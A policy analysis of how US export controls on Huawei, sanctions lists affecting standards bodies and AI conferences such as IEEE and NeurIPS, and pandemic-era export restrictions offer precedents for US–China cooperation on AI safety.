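3. On 15 May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended the foreign direct product rule to certain goods that the seller knew were going to Huawei. The new rule covered chips that Huawei had designed, if the design work used controlled American software or the plant used American equipment. TSMC had 120 days to ship what was already in production.
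4. Huawei could still buy a finished chip that another company, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, had designed.
5. On 17 August BIS removed the condition about the designer. A chip from a plant with American equipment now needed a licence "no matter from whose design", if the seller knew that Huawei was a party to the deal or that the chip would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered.

The last change left Huawei with almost no supplier of advanced chips, because no advanced chip plant ran without American machines. BIS counted a machine as essential if the plant used it at any stage of production, and Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Commerce tightens export control rules restricting Huawei's access* notes that this included testing equipment. TSMC could apply for a licence, but under the presumption of denial it had little hope of getting one for anything at the 5G level. TSMC made its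 last shipments to Huawei in September.

According to Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to US Technology Abroad* (2020), BIS said it was responding to Huawei's attempts to get round the earlier controls. Chip companies had asked BIS to limit the rule, and one industry association wanted an exemption for designs on the market since 2011 or before, which it considered much less important for security. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. When another commenter asked how a supplier could trace such long supply chains, BIS pointed to its guidance on what a seller ought to know about its customers. The rule's reliance on the seller's knowledge later proved to be a weakness.

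### The exception for security research

The August rule also contained an exception, which is its most important part for safety cooperation. When BIS listed Huawei in 2019, it issued a temporary licence to give phone companies and their customers time to switch. The licence allowed work to keep existing networks and phones running, and let researchers tell Huawei about security flaws.

In March 2020 BIS asked whether to keep the licence. All 13 companies and trade associations that replied wanted it to continue. Several argued that finding a flaw in a phone, then writing, testing and releasing a patch, takes multiple companies, including Huawei. They said millions of people would be left with unsafe phones if American companies could not work with Huawei. Twelve individual and anonymous commenters wanted the licence to end at once.

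BIS let most of the licence expire but made the part on cybersecurity research and the disclosure of flaws permanent, as footnote 2 to the Entity List. It concluded that such exchanges served American national security even when they involved Huawei. A separate rule in June 2020 had already allowed some exchange of technology with Huawei in standards bodies.

Strict controls and narrow technical cooperation can therefore exist together, at least on paper. The exception is close to what Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander want for AI, since it allows work on shared dangers without requiring anything in return. But BIS created it because American companies had millions of customers using Huawei's products, not as a result of talks with China.

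### Britain: losing confidence in an inspection

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks, despite an American campaign for a full ban. Six months later it reversed the decision, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and telling operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the changes to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

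Britain had relied on inspection. Since 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw, had examined the company's hardware and source code. The inspectors were often critical, and by 2019 they could offer only limited assurance that the risks were under control. But the government believed it understood the equipment well enough to manage them.

The US rule of May 2020 undermined that belief. If Huawei had to replace its chips and design tools, British inspectors would face unfamiliar products, which the National Cyber Security Centre expected to be less reliable and harder to check. The government gave this as its reason for the ban.

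On that account, a threat to Huawei's supply changed British policy after American persuasion had failed. The timing fits, since the reversal came two months after the rule. But the explanation also suited ministers, who could present a political retreat as a technical judgement. Dozens of the government's own MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March, and China had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong at the end of June. Both would have pushed Britain towards a ban. The American rule probably explains the timing of the reversal and may explain the reversal itself.

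For AI, the damage to the inspection arrangement is more worrying. The Banbury centre was a working example of one country testing another's technology with the supplier's consent, but its testing depended on a stable product. An export control that forces a developer to change its hardware and software quickly can make old test results useless, and in this case the harm fell on Britain, a US ally.

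### The European Union: common advice, uneven use

The European Union moved more slowly. In January 2020 it published a 5G "toolbox", a set of measures that member states agreed to use against risky suppliers. The toolbox did not include a ban (Fortune, 2020), and each country still made its own decisions about national security. An EU diplomat told Fortune that governments could use other laws, such as rules on defence purchasing, to limit Huawei further.

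More European governments have given themselves the power to restrict high-risk telecom suppliers than have used it. In a 2023 progress report, the European Commission counted 24 member states that had adopted or were preparing such powers and 10 that had imposed restrictions. It also said that the countries excluding Huawei and ZTE were justified in doing so. A year later, *Eleven EU countries took 5G security measures to ban Huawei, ZTE* (Kroet, 2024) reported one more country with restrictions. *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (Cullen International, 2026) covered 30 European countries and found that only ten, including nine in the EU, restricted the two companies in practice. The counts use different tests, so they do not prove that any country changed its policy, but they show little progress after 2023.

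A country can reduce its dependence on Huawei and ZTE without a formal plan, though the process may take years even with one. The journalist Théophane Hartmann reported that 17 EU countries, including the largest economies, lacked comprehensive plans to cut their use of the two companies' equipment. In Romania, which had restricted both companies, the Chinese share of 5G equipment fell from 61 to 44 per cent.

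*5G Toolbox in 2025*, by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, lists Belgium, Denmark, Portugal, Romania, Sweden and the Baltic states among the countries whose exclusions of Chinese suppliers led to lawsuits, Chinese retaliation or both. After Sweden banned Huawei in October 2020, the Swedish company Ericsson's share of a large China Mobile contract fell to about 2 per cent, from about 11 per cent the year before.

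In January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace advice with law. Under its draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the EU could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and then treat suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk. Mobile operators would have to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks within 36 months of the EU publishing a list of high-risk suppliers. They also could not install new ones, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) estimated that this would cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year over a three-year transition, or roughly €10 billion to €13 billion in all. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission argued that differences between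 national rules left some countries more exposed and that the weakness could spread to others.

China told the World Trade Organization in June that the EU's draft broke trade rules, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), also from Chinese state media, reports that the chief executives of 17 European operators warned that the cost could use up the money for building 5G and 6G networks. EU governments asked for a more flexible deadline that would depend on the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

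In late November 2026, EU governments reportedly dropped the plan to name countries such as China. *Cybersecurity Act* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, attributes the decision to fear of Chinese trade retaliation. The EU could still exclude individual companies, and *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that it is still trying to get Huawei out of critical systems. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

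Lost supply explains much less about decisions elsewhere in Europe than about Britain's. Huawei continued to deliver equipment to European operators after 2020, so no shortage forced governments to choose. Some accepted the security argument and acted on it. Others seem to have accepted it in principle but been deterred by the cost of acting on it or the risk to their exports to China. Trump had weakened the American case in May 2019 by saying that Huawei might form part of a trade deal, which made the security warning sound negotiable.

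Allies' support for a technology control depends partly on what they stand to lose, and China can increase those losses. The same would be true of an AI agreement that needed European governments to enforce limits on Chinese companies.

### Huawei's fall and recovery

Huawei's annual revenue shows when the controls began to hurt:

| Year | Revenue, billion yuan | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | Last full year before the Entity List |
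| 2019 | 859 | Listed in May |
| 2020 | 891 | Chips from TSMC stopped in September |
| 2021 | 637 | First full year without them |
| 2023 | 704 | First phone with a new advanced Chinese-made chip |
| 2025 | 881 | Almost back to the 2020 level |

Huawei's revenue kept growing for more than a year after the listing, then fell by 29 per cent in 2021. Part of that fall came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get chips for the brand's phones. The 2025 figure comes from *华为2025年营收8809亿元* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal 新浪网, and is not adjusted for inflation.

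The restrictions hurt Huawei's phone business most. *Huawei doubles down on smartphones as EV sales slow* (2026) quotes Richard Yu, who runs the consumer business, as saying that Huawei shipped more than 240 million phones at about the time the restrictions began. In 2021 it shipped about 35 million. The company had briefly led the world market in the second quarter of 2020, a year after it was added to the Entity List, when it was still receiving chips from TSMC. That timing suggests the foreign direct product rule did more damage than the listing, although losing Google's apps had already hurt sales outside China.

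Huawei made its comeback with Chinese substitutes for foreign technology. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. On 1 October 2026, China's National Day, it launched the Mate 90 with its own "LogicFolding" chip. It had also replaced Google's Android with its own operating system, HarmonyOS. In August 2026, Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the company again shipped more phones in China than anyone else and that the latest version of HarmonyOS ran on more than 80 million devices, according to *华为上半年营收4678亿元，同比增长9.55%* (2026) on the Chinese portal 凤凰网.

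Huawei's recovery is incomplete and has been expensive. Yu said the company sold only several million phones a year outside China, and hoped that Chinese chip production would one day be large enough to supply foreign markets. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) reports that research spending rose by 25 per cent to 121.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of revenue. Rising component prices also hurt profits, and not all of the research was about replacing American technology.

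Huawei also still earns money from foreign companies that use its inventions, because keeping its equipment out of a network does not remove its patents from the technology. Yicai Global's *Huawei's Patent Licensing Income Tops USD800 Million in 2025, VP Says* (2026) reports that Huawei first earned more from licensing its patents than it paid to license other companies' patents in 2021, the year its revenue fell sharply.

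All this supports the prediction that controls reduce their own leverage over time, although Huawei and the Chinese government were already trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. Huawei had designed chips since 2004, and the government had run a national chip fund since 2014. The controls made that work urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers a large customer with no other choice.

### Huawei's AI chips

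Huawei now also makes China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. TSMC produced Huawei's first large AI processor, the Ascend 910, in 2019. After Huawei lost access to TSMC, it turned to SMIC, which could not buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC used.

Huawei also regained access to chips made in Taiwan for a time. In October 2024 the analysis company TechInsights took apart a newer Ascend processor and found a TSMC chip inside. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for another Chinese customer, Sophgo, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo when the match was discovered. The August 2020 rule applied only if the seller knew that Huawei was involved, so a buyer could get around it by concealing the connection. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably obtained the chips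 or their designs in violation of the controls.

In September 2025 Huawei published an ambitious schedule for three new generations of Ascend chips, starting with the 950 in 2026, with memory of its own design. Its main weakness is the number of chips it can make. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's estimate for 2026 suggests that the gap with American firms is still very large.

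So far, the telecom precedent supports both those who think controls help AI safety cooperation and those who think they hinder it. The controls held Huawei back for years and still limit how many chips it can make. They also helped create a supplier that the US government cannot shut down and whose sales it cannot easily count. An agreement to limit AI computing power would have to include Huawei, which has little reason to trust American inspectors.

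### Which telecom tools the United States reused for AI

Several later measures on AI and software resemble the telecom rules. The legal text proves the connection for some of them, but for the rest the resemblance is the only evidence.

| Telecom tool | Later measure | Evidence of reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule for Huawei, 2020 (footnote 1) | A similar rule for chips going to listed Chinese AI and supercomputing organisations, October 2022 (footnote 4) | Documented: the two rules stand side by side in the same section of the regulations and use similar tests |
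| Commerce's powers under Executive Order 13873, 2019 | Ban on Kaspersky software, June 2024 | Documented: Commerce acted under the order |
| The same powers | Ban on cars with certain Chinese or Russian connection hardware and automated-driving software, January 2025 | Documented: the rule cites the order as its authority |
| Section 889 purchasing ban, 2018 | Ban on DeepSeek and certain other Chinese AI in Pentagon systems, in the defence act for 2026 | Inferred: Congress again used a defence act to exclude named Chinese suppliers, but wrote a separate ban |

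The strongest link between the Huawei restrictions and later AI controls is the method of control. In 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found a way to control foreign-made chips based on the equipment used to make them and who was buying them. Two years later it applied that method to organisations working on AI and supercomputers, and added a version for advanced chips going to China as a whole.

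The car rule shows how broadly an emergency power can be applied. The rule bars some automated-driving software from American roads, starting with 2027 model-year cars. It is based on an order that most people associated with Huawei, and it required no new law from Congress.

The link between Section 889 and the ban on Chinese models is weaker. Congress had also banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022, and that ban is at least as close a precedent for keeping an app like DeepSeek's off government computers. The supply-chain-risk label that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in 2026 also came from purchasing law, but not from Section 889.

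Footnote 2, the exception for security research, applies only to Huawei and its affiliates, and BIS included no equivalent in footnote 4 for research into dangerous flaws in AI models. Researchers can still publish what they find, but some flaws are too dangerous to publish before the developer has fixed them. An American laboratory would need a licence to privately share controlled technology to help a listed Chinese company fix such a flaw, though it might not need one to help Huawei patch a phone.

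## Sanctions lists in standards bodies and research conferences

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List to cut off its supplies, but for a time this also unintentionally kept the company's engineers out of technical committees and away from journal manuscripts. Because US law can treat a conversation as an export, companies and scientific societies had to work out which conversations were now illegal. Many gave up lawful exchanges to avoid any chance of breaking the law, a practice called over-compliance. Standards work and shared research, two of the four kinds of AI safety cooperation, are especially vulnerable to over-compliance because both depend on people explaining unfinished work to each other.

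### Why American companies held back from standards meetings

Engineers from rival companies write a technical standard by explaining their designs to each other, arguing and revising until they agree on a text. US export controls don't apply to the published text, but they can apply to the unpublished explanations that led to it. After May 2019, an American engineer who described a design in a closed meeting with Huawei staff might have been exporting technology without a licence.

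Open meetings carried less legal risk because the export regulations do not cover information released at events that any interested person can attend. On that basis, the IEEE Standards Association's *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual*, issued a week after Huawei was listed, let the company attend public sessions, submit proposals and vote. It kept listed companies out of closed technical discussions and told other participants to ask their own lawyers about private conversations, where engineers often settle details.

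The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) recounts that the temporary licence BIS issued after adding Huawei to the Entity List at first also covered work on 5G standards. BIS removed that permission in August 2019, saying that the existing rules were enough, and posted an advisory opinion on how they applied. It withdrew the opinion ten months later.

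CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* reports that some American firms limited or gave up their participation in standards bodies for fear of breaking the rules by accident. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later acknowledged that companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, partly because of listed organisations other than Huawei. It added that participants' employers are generally not known in these bodies, so an engineer could not always tell whether a listener worked for a listed organisation. Some standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

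This evidence comes largely from companies and associations that wanted an exemption, and BIS published no count of missed meetings. But BIS had little reason to exaggerate the harm done by its own rules. BIS also worried more about American influence than about cooperation. According to CSIS, Huawei held more patents essential to 5G than any other firm, and an American withdrawal would have given Chinese companies more say over the next standards.

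### Three exemptions in four years

BIS wrote its first lasting exemption in June 2020 and widened it twice.

| Date | Who may receive the technology | What companies may share | In what setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates | Low-level technology: items not on the Commerce Control List, or on it only for anti-terrorism reasons | Work on a standard in a "standards organization" |
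| September 2022 | Organisations on the Entity List, unless another licence rule applies | The same, plus low-level software and some encryption technology and software | Any activity meant to lead to a published standard |
| July 2024 | Anyone, including military end users | The same as in 2022 | The same, plus work on standards already published |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) set out the first version. All 22 relevant comments broadly supported it, but most said it did not remove the uncertainty. A company could now talk to Huawei in a standards meeting, but still needed a licence if another listed company attended.

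The 2022 rule dealt with that problem but left a similar one, because it lifted only the ordinary Entity List requirement. Since June 2020, BIS had added more than 400 organisations under other provisions. One commenter expected its legal department to forbid any meeting that a listed organisation might attend. Others described repeatedly checking the membership of standards bodies in case a member had come under a different restriction.

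In 2024 BIS stopped making exceptions for particular recipients and instead put qualifying exchanges outside the export regulations. A company that meets the conditions no longer has to check who else is taking part. BIS concluded that losing American participation was a far greater threat to national security than letting listed organisations see low-level technology.

### What the exemption covers in AI safety

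Under the 2024 text, an exchange must pass two tests. First, the technology or software must be absent from the Commerce Control List, listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, or covered by one of a few encryption entries. Second, the work must concern a published standard or one that the participants intend to publish. A standards body may charge for its documents or require membership, as long as any interested person can pay and join. Qualifying work includes drafting, revising, interpreting and applying a standard, as well as conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product meets the standard.

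In 2022 BIS asked whether the exemption was wide enough for AI. The 2024 rule has no special provision for AI, so the general tests apply:

- **Management standards.** Work on a successor to ISO/IEC 42001 should qualify easily, because it requires little or no controlled technology.
- **Published test methods.** Experts could draft a standard way to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks, provided they discuss only low-level technology.
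- **Joint testing against a published standard.** This can qualify as conformity assessment if the technology is low-level. It may qualify even when the testers meet in private, because the standard has to be public but the meeting does not.
- **Joint testing with secret methods.** This would not qualify. Testers often keep their hardest questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them, and a method that nobody intends to publish fails the second test.
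- **Standards for monitoring chips.** A tamper-proof counter of calculations would probably require details of advanced AI chips, which the United States controls for more than anti-terrorism reasons.
- **Incident reports.** A general exchange about accidents or attacks is not standards work, even if the people involved met in a standards body.

An exchange that does not meet these criteria can still be legal, because published research is outside the controls and some other exchanges need no licence. But the exemption is most useful for general standards and least useful for secret tests and the hardware used to verify limits.

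The gap for incidents was already causing problems in telecoms and computing. One organisation told BIS that the limits deprived it of time-sensitive information about cyber threats and software flaws. Another warned that listed companies, some of them very large, might not disclose the flaws they found if standards bodies excluded them. A channel for reporting AI incidents would depend on the same kind of disclosure.

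### IEEE and Huawei's reviewers, 2019

Scientific publishing also depends on confidential exchanges, because journal editors send manuscripts to other specialists for peer review before accepting them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a scientific society registered in New York, runs many such journals and more than 1,800 conferences and other events a year.

On 22 May 2019, six days after the Huawei listing, IEEE issued guidance on members who worked for listed organisations. They could still submit papers and speak at open conferences, but they could not see other people's manuscripts before acceptance, which in effect barred them from peer review. IEEE reasoned that the regulations exempt public information and that a manuscript under review is not yet public. It warned that the penalties for a breach included prison.

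Some of IEEE's guidance went further than even its own reading of the law required. Under its first question-and-answer sheet, the chair of a meeting that mixed technical and other business could exclude a Huawei employee from the whole meeting if opening and closing it for each topic was too much trouble.

On 30 May the China Computer Federation, the country's leading society of computer scientists, suspended cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society (Zhao, 2019, *China's Leading Computer Science Research Group Tells Members to Stay Away*). Sixth Tone (2019) reported that the federation also advised members not to submit papers, and Meng, in *China computer research body cuts ties with IEEE in protest*, reported that it would delete some IEEE journals from its list. IEEE's own president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, said the restrictions violated the academic community's basic values.

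IEEE lifted the limits on reviewers and editors on 2 June. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees* attributes the change to the US government's clarification that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing. IEEE had imposed the limits before it had the government's answer, and its president explained in Moura (2019), *A message from the IEEE President*, that the society had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from serious penalties.

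The new guidance, IEEE (2019), allowed Huawei employees to peer-review papers again but still told members to consult their own lawyers about private technical conversations. It also warned that emails with technical content to Huawei employees might be subject to export controls, even if sent to an IEEE address.

### NeurIPS and the wrong sanctions list, 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important in AI research, and Chinese institutions supply a large share of its papers. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, and their authors' most common affiliation was Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise and politics*.

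On 23 March 2026 the American foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook that applied US sanctions to submissions. The legal issue was different from IEEE's. Treasury sanctions forbid Americans to provide services to people and organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, and NeurIPS counts reviewing, editing and publishing as services. The restriction therefore depends on who the author works for, even if the research is already public.

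News reports differed on which institutions the rule covered. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) described a ban on institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions. An AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) described Huawei, the AI company SenseTime and the chipmaker SMIC as being on the SDN list. If that were right, all three companies would still be barred today.

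In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) explained that the handbook had linked to a government search tool that covered much more than NeurIPS was legally required to follow. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* identifies the tool as the sanctions search of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. It covers the SDN list and several other Treasury lists, including one that names Huawei, SenseTime and SMIC. That list restricts investment in Chinese companies with military links but does not forbid services to them. The tool does not search the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes many Chinese universities.

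The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and people or institutions that NeurIPS reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with one. It expressly accepts submissions from institutions the government classes as "Non-SDN". It therefore does not cover Huawei, which the handbook's link did. The corrected policy also wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department.

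Chinese organizations responded before the correction. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national umbrella body for scientists, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. Baptista reported for Reuters that CAST would direct the money to Chinese conferences, or to international ones that respected Chinese academics. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes CAST's complaint of "political hegemony" in academic exchanges.

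NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The timing suggests that the boycott hastened the reversal. Researchers outside China were angry too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a sanctioned institution, had already refused to review papers. Other researchers suggested moving the foundation out of US jurisdiction.

The boycott continued after the rule ended. The Wire China reported in April that CAST still would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists. A Chinese researcher who had helped run the review process in earlier years said that many colleagues would not submit, for fear of looking "politically incorrect" and harming their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive. These accounts come from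 a few people, most of them anonymous, and predate the May paper deadline. The list of authors at the December conference will show how many stayed away.

The narrower rule still excludes some researchers. In January 2026, ICLR, another leading AI conference, accepted a paper for a talk after reviewers scored it 8, 8, 8, 8 and 6. In April the organisers rejected it because of a Russian AI institute under US sanctions, according to besthub.dev's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*.

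IEEE faced a real legal question, which the US government answered. At NeurIPS, the law had not changed, and the organisers corrected their own mistake. China's response was stronger the second time. A professional society cut ties with one part of IEEE in 2019, but in 2026 a national body changed what it would fund and reward.

### Have American and Chinese AI researchers stopped working together?

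Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a database of academic literature. According to The Wire China, she found that the share of papers with both Chinese and American authors has declined in recent years, and that collaboration between the two countries in AI peaked in 2019. Zhang sees research networks splitting into one cluster around China and another around the United States.

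The peak coincides with the Huawei listing, but that is weak evidence that the listing caused the decline. Papers take months or years to produce, and most joint papers never involved Huawei. Several other things changed at about the same time:

- The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018, mainly ended up targeting scholars of Chinese heritage and made collaboration look risky.
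- The United States restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students in 2020.
- The pandemic stopped most of the travel through which researchers meet.
- In February 2020 Chinese ministries told universities to rely less on counts of papers in international indexes when judging staff.

The share of joint papers can also fall without any collaboration ending, if the number of papers by Chinese teams alone grows faster. Chinese computer scientists now publish far more than they did. The Association for Computing Machinery, an American society, published about 40,000 articles in 2025, and 40 per cent had a corresponding author in China, double the 2020 figure. The Web of Science also covers journals better than conferences, where much AI research appears.

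Zhang's figures show that the two research communities are becoming more separate, but not how much of this is due to sanctions lists. To isolate the lists' effect, researchers could compare Chinese universities on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones, before and after each listing, because visas and the pandemic would have affected both groups.

Interviews give a better idea of how the lists affect individual decisions. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A computer science professor at an American public university is very careful about contact with Chinese colleagues, even though all of the professor's research is public. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," the professor said. Much of this caution goes beyond what export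 controls require, but a clearer export rule would not remove the professor's worry, which was about unwanted scrutiny in general.

### Accidental damage or lasting fear

On one reading, the harm to standards and research was accidental, and governments can repair it with exemptions. BIS widened its standards exemption when companies showed where it fell short, and one organisation reported that the 2022 version had already reduced its compliance work. IEEE restored its reviewers in 11 days, and NeurIPS corrected its policy in four.

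The other reading is that fear of breaking the law persists after the government writes an exemption, because a lawyer who wrongly approves an exchange may expose an employer to prosecution, while wrongly forbidding one usually means only a missed meeting. This is especially so if using the exemption requires a technical judgement about each document. Earlier corrections did not prevent later mistakes either. In 2004 the Treasury stopped requiring journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, which let IEEE's journals keep handling work from Iran and Cuba, but NeurIPS still linked to the wrong list 22 years later.

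The first reading fits standards better, because the 2024 exemption is fairly simple to use and companies that want their designs in a standard have a commercial reason to return. But fully repairing the rules took five years, and BIS said only that it expected companies to find compliance easier, without giving evidence that they had returned. The second reading is more convincing for research, because academics gain less from any single meeting and an American exemption does not protect a Chinese scientist who fears being penalised at home for attending. The NeurIPS boycott also fits the prediction that controls can reduce cooperation in fields they do not cover.

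AI safety work probably has more in common with academic research than with telecom standards. Commenters told BIS that complicated exemptions favour large companies, because small organisations cannot afford the same legal advice. Many groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities are small. If such a group cannot tell whether an exemption covers a joint test with a Chinese laboratory, it may find it easier to cancel the test.

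## Export bans and supply-chain orders during the COVID-19 pandemic

The controls described so far mostly targeted particular companies or institutions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments restricted exports of masks, vaccines and vaccine ingredients mainly because they feared shortages at home. These restrictions tested cooperation against a shared danger, because a virus that one country fails to contain can spread to all the others. Chips ran short in the same period, and China extended its export controls to the kind of algorithm TikTok uses.

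### Masks, respirators and gloves

By 23 April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports because of the pandemic, according to the World Trade Organization's (WTO) *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Most of the measures covered medical supplies, especially face masks and shields, but some covered food and toilet paper. WTO rules generally forbid export bans but allow temporary ones to relieve a critical shortage of an essential product. Members must report such measures within six months, and only 13 of the 46 members with restrictions had done so at that point, counting the EU as one member. A hospital looking for a new supplier could not wait six months to learn which countries were still selling.

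On 14 March, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/402* (2020), which required a licence to send masks, goggles, gloves or protective clothing outside the Union. It used an emergency power in the EU's general export rules, which limited the measure to six weeks. One stated reason was that other countries, including some of Europe's usual suppliers, had already restricted exports. France and Germany had restricted sales even to other EU countries, and the Commission wanted a common external rule to replace those internal barriers. It soon exempted neighbours such as Switzerland and Norway, noting that their supply chains were closely tied to the EU's. A successor regulation expired on 25 May, and the UK government's *Personal protective equipment (PPE)* (2020) confirmed that the EU would not renew it.

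In early April, the White House asked 3M to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M (2020) publicly objected, warning that health workers there depended on its respirators and that other countries would probably retaliate, leaving the United States with fewer respirators overall. The company had just obtained China's approval to ship 10 million respirators to the United States. 3M kept supplying Canada and Latin America, and the government used the Defense Production Act to obtain 167 million respirators from the company's Chinese plants (Bown 2022, *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*).

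The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the same Act to issue a wider order, *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020). Under the order, customs officers held outgoing shipments of five kinds of respirators, masks and gloves from 7 April, and FEMA decided whether to release each shipment, buy it or send it back for domestic use. Manufacturers with regular foreign customers were exempt if they had sold at least 80 per cent of their US output of the product domestically over the previous year. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2020) called the order a novel kind of export restriction.

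Ten days later FEMA exempted shipments to Canada and Mexico, charitable donations and diplomatic cargo. In its Federal Register notice (2020), FEMA argued that sick workers in those two countries could interrupt supply chains that Americans relied on, and that blocking humanitarian goods would create an opportunity for "strategic competitors". FEMA later extended the order to June 2021 and added syringes and needles.

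### American priority orders for vaccines

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the US government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. Bown explains that a vaccine company with a "priority-rated" contract had to pass the rating on to its suppliers, who passed it on to theirs. If an American vaccine plant with a rated order and a foreign plant both wanted the same filters, the American plant's order came first, even if the foreign plant had ordered earlier. Suppliers could not charge more for rated orders, and the law protected them from claims by customers whose orders they delayed.

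By autumn 2020 the government had contracts for at least 100 million doses of each of six vaccine candidates. Five of the six contracts had priority ratings. Pfizer had refused a rating, but it asked for help when it had trouble getting supplies, and received one in December. The ratings also hurt other patients. Catalent, which bottled vaccines, had to break a contract to bottle a drug for thyroid eye disease.

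In February 2021 the Biden administration announced that Pfizer's priority would also cover certain pumps and filtration equipment. On 16 April Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, appealed to Biden on Twitter to lift an "embargo" on raw materials. Fortune (2021) reported that the shortages included bags and filters. According to the Associated Press' *Indian vaccine maker asks US to ease export curbs*, switching to other suppliers could have caused a delay of up to six months.

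American officials denied imposing any "outright bans", The Hindu's *Biden administration denies 'outright ban' on vaccine raw materials* reported. Bown also calls the embargo charge factually incorrect. But supplies were short, and an executive at ABEC, which makes the disposable bags used in vaccine production, said in May 2021 that many customers were reporting waits of 10 to 12 months. The priority system helped determine which customers waited longest. Bown and Bollyky (2021) conclude that the American contracts were a response to global shortages and did not cause them, but that their opaque terms let critics assume the worst.

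Bown suggests the contracts may still have made the shortages worse. A supplier that can't raise its prices has less reason to build another production line, especially one that may stand idle after the pandemic. American officials also knew much less about factories in Europe and India than about American ones, so they could not ration inputs well across borders. They began working with European officials on this in March 2021, and with Indian officials in April, after Poonawalla's complaint. In June they removed the priority ratings from three vaccines that American regulators had not authorised. NDTV's *Adar Poonawalla Thanks Biden, Jaishankar As US Lifts Vaccine Embargo* (2021) shows that many Indians still thought the ratings were an export ban.

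### Europe's licences and the shipment to Australia

In January 2021 AstraZeneca told the EU that it would deliver far fewer doses than planned that quarter. The European Commission responded on 29 January with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* (2021), which required a licence to export any vaccine that the EU had ordered in advance. The country where the vaccine was made had two working days to draft a decision. If the Commission disagreed, it had one more day to issue an opinion, which the country had to follow. Exports through COVAX, the shared vaccine programme, were exempt, as were exports to 92 poorer economies and most of the EU's neighbours.

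The scheme did not exempt Britain. On the day the Commission adopted it, the Commission announced that it would suspend part of the Brexit agreement to stop vaccines reaching Britain through Northern Ireland. The British and Irish governments protested, and the Commission withdrew the plan within hours.

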